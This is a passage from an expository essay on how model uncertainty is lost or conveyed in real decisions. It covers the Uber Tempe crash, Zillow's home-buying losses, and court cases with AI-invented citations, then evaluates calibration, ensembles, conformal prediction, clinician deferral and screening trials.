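They were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, and 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake because of the fault. They needed a supervisor's approval to decline these cases, which may have discouraged them from declining more. For scores below the mandatory level, there was no clear sign that they discounted those that were too high.

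The screen didn't show how uncertain the score was or which facts had gone into it. The workers got help from the call itself and from the county's records, which still had a family's correct history. A worker who read about earlier investigations in those records could see that a case was serious, even if the model had counted them as zero and she didn't know the score was wrong.

The workers also had time to read the records, and they had learned to judge cases before the model existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who have the score from the start of the job would do as well. They also say that showing workers the model's inputs might have helped them notice the false zeros, but might instead have led them to trust the summary and stop reading the original records.

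Access to correct information doesn't always prevent automation bias, as the students in the flying simulation showed. The call workers were trained professionals dealing with real children, which may have made them more careful, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

### Separating missing uncertainty from other faults

Neither the Epic studies nor the hotline study compared staff who saw only a score with staff who also saw how uncertain it was. The first Epic model had several faults, including poor ranking, poor calibration and a doubtful definition of sepsis. If Epic had stated the uncertainty accurately, hospitals might have rejected the model or relied on it less, but the model would still have been poor at identifying which patients would develop sepsis. The second version changed the type of model, addressed earlier design problems and allowed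 local adjustment, so it is unclear how much any one of these changes contributed to its better results.

The studies also provide little evidence about harm to patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues didn't measure whether the new version reduced deaths. Their definition of sepsis required a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so they couldn't count patients whose sepsis nobody treated. An alert might also have led a doctor to order those tests and drugs, and the alert would then have been counted as correct. The researchers think this had little effect, because sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

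The hotline study has a different weakness, because the fault didn't affect families at random. False zeros could lower a family's score only if its history contained something to leave out, and workers might have investigated such families more often regardless of the score. The data can't show how often workers doubted a score and how often they just gave more weight to the records.

A hospital could directly test the effect of leaving out uncertainty by giving all its staff the same scores and adding a checked statement of uncertainty for a randomly chosen half. It would have to compare how quickly patients were treated and how many died, as well as how often staff agreed with the model.

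## Investigations of failures: where the doubt was lost

Nobody can run a randomised trial of a fatal crash. After a failure, investigators have to reconstruct what happened from logs, accounts and testimony. Three questions help to judge whether missing uncertainty played a part:

- Did the system compute how uncertain it was?
- Did that information reach the person or program that acted?
- Would acting on it have changed the outcome?

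If the system never computed its uncertainty, the model needs work. If the system computed it but the information was lost before it reached the decision-maker, the screen or the connection between programs needs work. If acting on the uncertainty would have changed nothing, the failure had another cause.

### The crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a Volvo test car driven by software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

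Uber's software first classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle's goal, for example, was usually to follow its lane. Finally, the software planned the car's own movements around these predictions.

Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions and treated the object as new. It assigned no goal to objects in the class "other", so it predicted that they would stay where they were. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it treated them as possible obstacles only if they were already directly in the car's path.

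| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
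| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

All this time, the woman was walking across the road towards the car's lane, and the car was approaching at about 45 mph. When the software kept the same classification for her long enough, it could use some of her earlier positions, but it predicted that she would travel along the road like a vehicle or a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it lost those positions and predicted that she would stand still.

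At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. In such an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. When the delay ended, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to soften a collision. The car was still doing 39 mph just before it hit her.

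By the time the delay began, the software had already lost most of its chance to stop the car. Uber's limits allowed braking of up to 7 m/s², increasing by at most 5 m/s² each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within those limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. At 2.7 seconds before impact, the software was still switching between classes, and the car was about 52 metres away and could have stopped in about 42. If the software had braked in response to that uncertainty, it could have avoided the crash without exceeding Uber's limits.

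### How "unknown" became "stationary"

The NTSB's timeline gives the class chosen at each moment but no probabilities, so we can't tell from it whether the software computed any. But the class "other" meant that the software hadn't identified the object, and the repeated switching between classes was another sign of uncertainty. The prediction step turned "other" into a definite forecast that the object wouldn't move. It also dropped the object's earlier positions, which were the best evidence that the forecast was wrong. It generated several possible paths for each object but based all of them on the latest class.

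The software also didn't warn the operator in time. It gave no alert when the one-second delay began, and alerted her only when the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. She had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, while her phone streamed a video.

Uber's software passed on only its best guess, as is common in self-driving cars. *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (2021) describes the typical arrangement, in which the perception step passes on only the most likely state of each object and the forecasting step treats that state as certain.

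Suppose the perception step gives an object a 45% chance of being a vehicle, 35% of being a bicycle and 20% of being a pedestrian. Suppose also that the chance of it entering the car's lane is 0.5% for a vehicle, 5% for a bicycle and 60% for a pedestrian. The overall chance is then

$$0.45 \times 0.005 + 0.35 \times 0.05 + 0.20 \times 0.60 \approx 14\%.$$

If the perception step passes on only the label "vehicle", the next step uses a 0.5% chance that the car needs to brake. If the benefit of braking in time is 99 times the harm of braking needlessly, the car should brake whenever that chance is above 1%. The full probabilities put it above 1%, so the car would brake if it had them, but with only the label it would carry on. No later step can correct this, because the label is the same whether its probability was 45% or 99%.

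*Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (2021) found that giving the class probabilities to a forecasting model improved its predictions when the perception step had made mistakes, without reducing overall accuracy. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) extends the comparison to planning the car's own movements.

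Probabilities alone might not have been enough in Tempe, because Uber's software assigned no goal to pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the person's observed speed, and only after it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian. If this made the 60% in the example close to zero, the overall chance would fall from 14% to about 2%. Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, so the company knew about the danger.

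Uber later replayed the sensor data through newer software that kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed. Uber told the NTSB that this version classified the woman correctly from 88 metres away and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is good evidence that better software could have prevented the crash. But Uber ran the test itself, and because the new version included other changes, the test can't show how much keeping the positions contributed.

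Other safeguards could have worked too. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB also calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

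### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell them. It could make money on a home only if the resale price exceeded the purchase price and all other costs, so it had to turn a forecast of the resale price into a definite offer.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow's home-buying programme bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. Michigan Public (2021) reports that the programme lost about $304 million that quarter because Zillow had paid more for homes than it then expected to sell them for. The loss was about $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter, although some of it may have come from earlier purchases. In November, Zillow announced that it would close the programme and cut a quarter of its staff.

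In Zillow's (2021) announcement, chief executive Rich Barton said "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". He added that expanding further would make the company's earnings too volatile. His explanation combines forecast errors with the decision to expand, but leaves out the sellers, who decided which of Zillow's offers became purchases.

A buyer can lose money on unbiased forecasts because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose Zillow's forecast errors have a standard deviation of $20,000, and it offers $20,000 less than it expects to get for each home. Suppose also that sellers know what their homes will fetch and will accept up to $20,000 less for a quick sale. They then accept whenever the forecast is too high and refuse otherwise. The forecasts for the homes Zillow buys are too high by $16,000 on average, so it earns only $4,000 per home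 before costs. If the standard deviation is $40,000, the average error among accepted offers is $32,000 and Zillow loses $12,000 per home. This resembles the optimizer's curse, except that the sellers select the homes. A buyer who knows only the best guess can't tell how large a discount to take.

The decision to expand matters because independent errors largely cancel out over many homes, but an error shared by every forecast doesn't. If 9,680 forecasts have independent errors with a standard deviation of $40,000, the error in their total has a standard deviation of only about $4 million. If the whole market ends up 5% below the forecast and the average home costs $400,000, the loss is about $194 million, and buying twice as many homes would double that loss.

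Zillow had paused buying in October, citing a renovation backlog and limited capacity, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* attributes the closure to both the difficulty of forecasting prices six months ahead and the amount of capital required. These explanations are compatible, since a backlog delays sales, which means forecasts have to reach further ahead and more money is tied up in homes. A chief executive also has some reason to blame an unpredictable market rather than his company's buying.

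Barton's statement implies that managers had some idea of the forecast error but underestimated it. It doesn't show whether each forecast came with an interval or whether anyone used one to set offers. A more realistic estimate of the error would probably have reduced the losses, because Zillow could have offered less or bought fewer homes. In that quarter it bought 6,648 more homes than it sold, so slower expansion would have limited the losses even with the same forecasts.

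### Court cases that didn't exist

In 2023, lawyers suing the airline Avianca gave a New York court a brief that cited at least six decisions invented by ChatGPT. An invented citation has the same parts as a real one, such as the names of the parties, a court and a year. Readers take these details as a sign that the case exists because a person normally has to look up the case to give them, but a language model can write them without looking anything up. The model computes probabilities only for its wording, and an ordinary chat window doesn't display them.

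Steven Schwartz, one of the lawyers, testified that he had assumed ChatGPT was a kind of "super search engine" and could not invent cases, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. His firm's legal database had only limited access to federal cases. Inner City Press reported from the hearing that he had searched for one of the decisions, failed to find it and cited it anyway, thinking some cases weren't on Google.

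In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. He had a much stronger warning than a confidence score, but he explained it away. When the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers on his side submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000. He also noted that fake decisions waste the opponent's time and money as well as the court's time.

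Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a 2026 trademark case in which 14 of the 60 decisions cited in a brief didn't exist. The lawyer said he found cases through an internet search, put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. The reviews must have either missed the invented cases or added them. If each round had independently caught 80% of the invented cases already in the brief, fewer than one in a hundred would have remained after all three, but rounds of review that share the same weaknesses offer much less protection.

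The court asked the lawyer to explain himself. His reply contained another false citation, and so did a later brief. In February 2026, the judge entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a decision on the merits. In October, she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

Neither account mentions a confidence score that reached the lawyers. But a score would rarely have changed what they should have done, because checking a citation takes so little time. Suppose it takes five minutes to look up a case, and filing an invented one does as much harm as losing 50 hours of work. Then looking up a case is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is invented is above 1 in 600. If each of the 60 citations in a brief independently has a 1% chance of being invented, there is a 45% chance that at least one is.

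Lawyers still need to check the output of specialist tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before they answer. A lawyer mainly needs to know that nobody has verified the output. A percentage chance of error beside each citation would make a difference only if it were extremely low and very well calibrated.

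### Counting the court cases

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026. Many of these cases involve people without a lawyer, and not all of them led to a penalty. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October and found that lawyers were involved in 587 of the 1,492 American entries. Of these, 116 were marked as having led to a professional sanction. Among the lawyers' cases with a dollar figure, the median was $3,000.

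In February 2026, a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 (Fifth Circuit, 2026). She had used AI to write most or all of a brief without checking it, and had not been forthcoming when the court asked about it.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, lists 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second and 376 from the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models for the fall. The fall may be smaller than it looks, though, because some decisions seem to be added to the database late. The database had 1,455 cases on May 17 and 729 more by October 10, but at the quarterly rates it would have gained only about 650 in that time.

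### Why failures can't show how often this happens

These cases all came to light because something went wrong and someone investigated. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Their software may often have reclassified an object without causing harm, and nobody would have investigated. A company that relied on equally poor forecasts to buy homes just before prices rose would have made money and had nothing to explain. Charlotin's database also can't show how often failures occur, because nobody knows how many lawyers use AI or how many invented citations go unnoticed.

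A defect that appears in nearly every failure may not be the cause. If nine in ten failed systems pass bare labels from one program to the next, but nine in ten successful systems do too, those rates are no evidence against bare labels. The evidence against them in the Tempe crash is the second-by-second record, which shows how the software turned each new label into a wrong prediction.

Hindsight also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. We now know that the object was a woman crossing the road, but a car that braked hard whenever it reclassified an object might cause other accidents. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased after it removed the one-second delay and made other changes, but by then it was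 testing at no more than 25 mph.

Assigning a percentage of the Tempe crash to lost uncertainty makes little sense. An attentive operator could have prevented it, and the Volvo's own brakes or software that remembered where the woman had been probably could have too. Most of the crash could be attributed to the lack of any one of these, so the shares would add up to more than 100%. The risk from the class changes is easier to measure. Uber could have counted them on ordinary drives and checked how much more often a dangerous situation followed when an object's class kept changing than when it stayed the same.

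## Tests of models built to report their uncertainty

Engineers can add an uncertainty estimate to a model in several ways, which differ in the resources they need and in what they guarantee. Few trials with patients have tested any of them.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the cheapest correction for an overconfident classifier. It divides the numbers that the network computes for the classes by one constant, the temperature T, before softmax turns them into shares:

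$$s_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two classes' scores differ by 2, dividing the scores by T = 2 halves the difference and lowers the leading class's probability from 88% to 73%. Engineers choose T using held-out cases, which have known answers and were kept out of training. They pick the value that minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the right answer. If the network gave its leading class 88% in every case and was right in 73% of them, T would be about 2.

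Changing the temperature doesn't change which class ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues, who had measured overconfidence in image classifiers, reported that adjusting this one constant cut the calibration error of their 110-layer network from about 17% to about 1%.

A single temperature can't correct errors that differ between groups. If the network is underconfident for older patients and overconfident for younger ones, scaling can make its confidence correct on average but leave it wrong for both groups. With two classes, scaling also leaves the order of the confidence scores unchanged, so it doesn't make wrong predictions easier to find. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, concludes more generally that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. The temperature is also fitted to old cases, so it may be wrong for a new scanner.

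### Ensembles and dropout

A single network gives one set of probabilities, but other networks might fit the same training data equally well and give different probabilities. A full Bayesian calculation would average the probabilities from all possible networks, giving more weight to those the data make more plausible. Kompa and colleagues explain that nobody can do this exactly for most neural networks, so researchers approximate it with a small sample of networks.

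An ensemble is a sample of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Engineers average the networks' probabilities. Dropout sampling needs only one network. Engineers run it many times on the same case, switching off a random selection of its internal units each time, and average the results.

Disagreement within the sample is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. If p̄ is the average of the M probability distributions and H is entropy, then

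$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \text{disagreement}.$$

Suppose two networks both give a patient a 30% risk. The entropy of their average prediction is 0.88 bits, and so is each network's own entropy, so the disagreement is zero. If one network gives 0% and the other 60%, the average prediction is still 30%, but the networks' own entropies are 0 and 0.97 bits, which average 0.49. The remaining 0.40 bits measure the disagreement.

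An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation to train and run as one. Dropout sampling avoids the extra training but still needs many runs per case. Rabanser found a substitute for choosing when to abstain that needs less computation. It compares copies of a single network saved at different stages of its training.

None of these methods guarantees that the disagreement has the right size. With dropout, for example, a very simple network's prediction might come from one unit, which the program switches off half the time and doubles otherwise. If the network predicts 10 on average, it will give 0 half the time and 20 the other half, whether it was trained on a hundred cases or a million, because the spread here reflects the chosen dropout rate.

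In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many methods with an ordinary single network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They first let each model decline its least certain cases and measured its accuracy on the rest. The single network was highly competitive, and the methods that beat it mostly relied on ensembles. They then mixed in pictures unlike the training data, such as close-ups of textures, and tested whether epistemic uncertainty could pick them out. Ensembles did clearly better than the single network on this test, so the extra computation that ensembles need is easiest to justify where unfamiliar cases are likely. Two methods that train one network to output its own epistemic uncertainty did worse than the ordinary network at declining cases and were among the worst at spotting unfamiliar ones.

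### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's output into a prediction set with guaranteed average coverage. Suppose a hospital has a model that gives probabilities for several diagnoses, and 99 held-out patients with known diagnoses. The hospital scores the model's error on each patient as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis, so a probability of 80% gives a score of 0.2. To target 90% coverage, the hospital sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off.

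For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis whose score is at or below the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.7, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives a patient an 80% probability of pneumonia and 20% of COVID-19, the set contains only pneumonia, but at 55% and 45% it contains both. If four diagnoses have 25% each, the set is empty. Kompa and colleagues point out that an empty set can serve as an abstention, because no diagnosis is probable enough.

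This covers 90% of new patients because of how a new patient's score for her true diagnosis ranks when added to the other 99. The hospital doesn't know this score yet, but it exists. If no two scores are equal and she comes from the same source as the others, so that the order in which the 100 patients arrived carries no information, her score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.

- If her rank is 90 or lower, at most 89 of the other scores are below hers. The 90th smallest of the others is therefore above hers, and the set contains her diagnosis.
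- If her rank is 91 or higher, at least 90 of the other scores are below hers. The cut-off is one of these, so the set leaves her diagnosis out.

Her diagnosis is in the set for exactly 90 of the 100 equally likely ranks, so the probability is 90%. Ties can only raise it. With n held-out cases and a target of 1 − α, the cut-off is the k-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad \Pr(\text{covered}) \ge \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

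The brackets mean rounding up. The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate or calibrated. If a model gave each of ten diagnoses a probability of 10% every time, every score would be 0.9 and every set would contain all ten diagnoses, so the sets would meet the coverage guarantee but the hospital would learn nothing from them.

The 90% is also an average over the possible groups of 99 held-out patients. The cut-off from one group may be too high or too low, so coverage of future patients varies from group to group, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 999 held-out patients, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

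The guarantee fails when new patients come from a different source. If a new scanner produces blurrier images, more of the true diagnoses may get low probabilities. If a quarter of the true diagnoses have scores above the old cut-off, coverage is only 75%, and the sets look no different to the doctor. Kompa and colleagues mention an extension that handles a change in the mix of patients, but only if the relation between a patient's features and her diagnosis stays the same.

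### What average coverage can hide

Suppose the sets include the true diagnosis for 95% of patients in a group that makes up 80% of the total, and for 70% of the rest. Average coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, as promised. Among 1,000 patients, the sets miss the true diagnosis for 40 of the 800 in the larger group and 60 of the 200 in the smaller one.

Average coverage can be especially misleading for rare illnesses. If 1% of the women in a screening programme have cancer, a method that returned the set "healthy" for every woman would have 99% coverage but miss every cancer. Kompa and colleagues compare average coverage to the five-year survival rate for everyone with a certain cancer, which may differ a lot from an individual patient's chances.

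Hofman and colleagues measured the gap between average coverage and the coverage of individual sets, using data that several people had labelled. If seven out of ten annotators choose one label and three choose another, one can treat 70% and 30% as the true probabilities and check whether a set contains at least 90% of the total. On a dataset of mouse bones, the basic method described above averaged 90% coverage, but only 74% of individual sets reached 90%. A method that adapts more to difficult cases raised this share to 79% but increased the average set size from 1.5 labels to 1.8. On artificial data, the basic method again averaged 90% coverage, but only 61% of sets reached 90%. These percentages show how often sets fell short of 90%, but not by how much.

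### Deferring to a clinician

A model can also pass a case to a person whenever its confidence is below a threshold, though this takes up that person's time. Testing the model on held-out cases can give an upper limit on its error rate for the cases it keeps. If it was wrong on 20 of 1,000 held-out cases above the threshold, one can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar cases is below about 3%. Passing on the other cases helps only if the person does better on them than the model would have.

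Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) built CoDoC, a system that takes the clinician's errors into account. They describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2023. CoDoC uses past patients' model scores, clinicians' decisions and true results to estimate how often the model and the clinician are each right at each score. It then defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician is right more often. Chow's rule, by comparison, sets a fixed penalty for deferral.

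The estimates are hard to make because few of the past patients had cancer. Many different thresholds can fit a small set of records equally well, and some of them will work badly on new patients. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores to avoid this. Smoothing did better on new cases than a direct search for the best thresholds when the set of records was small, but made almost no difference when it was large.

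The researchers tested CoDoC on stored mammograms and chest X-rays. The table gives sensitivity (the share of ill people identified) followed by specificity (the share of healthy people cleared).

| Test | Clinicians alone | Model alone | With deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, two readers | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| US mammograms, one reader | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |
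| Tuberculosis, product 3 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |
| Tuberculosis, product 5 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 92.8% / 69.1% | 91.8% / 71.7% |

The British test covered 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the usual British process, two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC would have found as many cancers as that process while recalling 41 women per 1,000 instead of 48 and requiring 0.7 readings per woman instead of 2.1. The paper's summary gives a 25% reduction in false positives, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

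The American result looks more impressive, but the test set included only about 30 cancers, judging by the published counts, so one missed cancer changes the sensitivity by more than 3 percentage points. The gain in specificity is more reliable because it was measured on about 7,000 healthy women.

For tuberculosis, the researchers used five commercial products and the records of 23,954 people screened in Dhaka, with half the records set aside for testing. Deferral to a radiologist improved three of the products but not the two most accurate, which were already much better than the radiologists. Product 5 gained specificity with deferral but lost sensitivity, and changing its alarm threshold can produce the same trade-off. The researchers then tried to find the best result possible for any deferral rule based on the confidence score. They allowed up to ten separate ranges of scores for deferral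 and let the system learn from the test cases, which would be invalid in an ordinary test. Even so, deferral hardly improved on the two products alone. A hospital can run this check on its own records before it pays for radiologists to read deferred cases.

CoDoC also worked at a new hospital, but only after training on local results. The British and American mammogram model was less accurate at a new American centre. After CoDoC was trained on 8,783 cases from that centre, screening with it found 6.9 percentage points more of the cancers than a single reader did, with an interval from 0.4 to 13.2 points. In the British data, Dvijotham and colleagues found that the model cleared fewer healthy women over 70 than the readers did. CoDoC was not given the women's ages but deferred more of these cases to readers. It still did no better for this group than a reader alone.

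All these results come from simulations. The clinicians had read the images in their normal work, easy and hard alike, and did not know that a program would later use some of their decisions. A radiologist who sees only the doubtful cases might become more careful, more tired or more likely to recall patients. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a similar system for liver scarring that reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the model was better at recognising early scarring.

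### A trial that allocated readers by risk

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast cancer screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported group, the system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the scores, and for the higher-scoring images they also saw marks on suspicious areas.

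*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The counts come from Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening*.

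| Result | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. The headline is wrong about the cancers, because the AI group had fewer interval cancers. Reports of a 12% reduction in interval cancers also overstate the certainty, because the 95% interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher than without it, and it did.

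Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the drop in interval cancers should have been much larger. Most of the extra cancers would probably have appeared later or not at all, and only longer follow-up can show how many women benefited from the higher sensitivity. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* adds that the trial used one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists.

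MASAI is good evidence that a model's score can direct human attention, but the score measured risk, not uncertainty. The two differ because an outcome is equally uncertain at a risk of 1% and a risk of 99%. In screening, though, sorting women by either gives almost the same order, because nearly all the risks are below 50%, where a higher risk also means a more uncertain outcome.

The score doesn't show epistemic uncertainty, though. If a mammogram looked unlike anything in the training data, the system could still give it a score of 3, and only one radiologist would read it. An ensemble whose members disagreed about that image might have sent it to two radiologists, but the trial didn't test this. The trial also can't separate the effect of choosing how many radiologists read each mammogram from the effect of showing them the system's scores and marks.

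A second trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used AI risk scores to choose women with clear mammograms for an extra MRI scan. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that, among the women with high scores, those who had the scan had a rate of "early detection failure" more than five times lower than those who didn't. This comparison shows the value of MRI for the women the model selected, but not whether the model selected them better than another method would have.

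### Weather forecasts

Weather services can test their uncertainty estimates every day. For decades they have run a physical simulation of the atmosphere dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions and measured uncertainty by the spread of the results. In July 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a machine-learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, alongside its physical one. The centre said the new ensemble was up to 20% better on some measures, including surface temperature, although it worked on a coarser grid.

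The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration introduced its own machine-learned ensemble in December 2025, and a hybrid that combines it with the agency's physical ensemble. In the agency's early tests, the hybrid did better than either ensemble alone. Both services evaluated their own products, mostly by average performance, which gives little weight to rare extremes.

AIFS ENS learns its spread from a version of a score that rewards an ensemble for being as wide as its errors justify. For members x₁ to x_M and an outcome y, the basic score is

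$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i |x_i - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_i\sum_j |x_i - x_j|,$$

and lower is better. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be 10 or 20 degrees with equal probability. If every member predicts 15, the average error is 5 and there is no spread to subtract, so the score is 5. If half the members predict 10 and half 20, the average error is still 5, but the second term subtracts 2.5, so the score is 2.5. If half predict 5 and half 25, the average error rises to 10, the second term subtracts 5, and the score is 5 again. An ensemble can therefore lose by being too narrow or too wide.

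### When every model shares the error

The main objection to all these methods is that an uncertainty estimate is itself a model output, so people can trust it too much for the same reasons they trust a bare prediction. *Escape from Model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) warns against treating quantities inside a model as though they described the real world. For example, the spread of an ensemble measures only how much its members differ, so it can't reveal an error they all share.

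Suppose fifty forecasts have a standard deviation of 1 degree, and all are about 3 degrees too warm because they leave out the same process. Their range will extend about 2 degrees either side of the average, and the actual temperature will usually fall outside it. Adding a hundred more forecasts with the same omission would only make the wrong average more precise. Uber's software had a similar omission, because it assigned no goal to pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk. Fifty copies of it would have agreed with one another because they all shared that omission.

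Thompson and Smith describe two ways to assess how far models may differ from reality. If outcomes arrive often, as with weather, forecasters can test a model repeatedly on cases that weren't used to build it. For the climate decades from now, repeated testing isn't possible, so experts have to judge how far reality may differ from everything in the models. Their judgement may also be wrong, but it can include possibilities that no model in the ensemble represents.

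Rabanser shows that a model's owner can also deliberately manipulate its uncertainty to hide errors or deny service while the model stays accurate. A lender could, for example, make its model report low confidence for applicants the lender doesn't want, then give that as the reason for declining them. An audit of calibration can expose this. If the model reports 60% confidence for a group of applicants but is right about 95% of them, the low confidence is probably artificial. Rabanser combines such audits with proofs that the audited model is the one in use.

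### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated

Entropy calculations like the one for the two networks appear to split uncertainty into a part from chance and a part from ignorance. If the split works well, the ignorance part should be a good guide to which data to collect, because more data can reduce only ignorance. Hofman and colleagues tested this with active learning, in which a program starts with some labelled cases and repeatedly chooses more for a person to label. On two tabular datasets, each program started with 1,000 labelled cases and chose 1,000 more in each of ten rounds.

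Choosing which examples to label by total uncertainty consistently beat choosing them by epistemic uncertainty. No method beat an ordinary network when the examples labeled were those where its two leading classes had the closest probabilities, and most methods did not beat an ordinary network with randomly chosen examples. Ensembles did better on photographs, but mainly because they were already better predictors. The difference between choosing by total and by epistemic uncertainty was also smaller on photographs.

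Hofman and colleagues think uncertainty from chance may be highest near the boundary between two classes, where new labels are useful. They also allow that the estimates of epistemic uncertainty may be at fault, and not the idea. Either explanation fits the near-perfect correlations that Kirchhof and colleagues cite between estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty. Disagreement in an ensemble is still useful for spotting unfamiliar cases, but someone who wants to know whether more data would help should collect some and see if the predictions improve.

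### Scores that don't match the decision

Researchers usually compare uncertainty methods by general measures such as the Brier score, which may not favour the method that leads to the best decisions. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, ask which decisions each measure implicitly assumes. They consider a person who acts when the probability is above a threshold c, with costs that make this the right threshold. A missed case then costs 1 − c and a false alarm costs c. If an ill patient gets probability f, she goes untreated at every threshold from f to 1. Averaging her cost over all thresholds, and doubling it, gives

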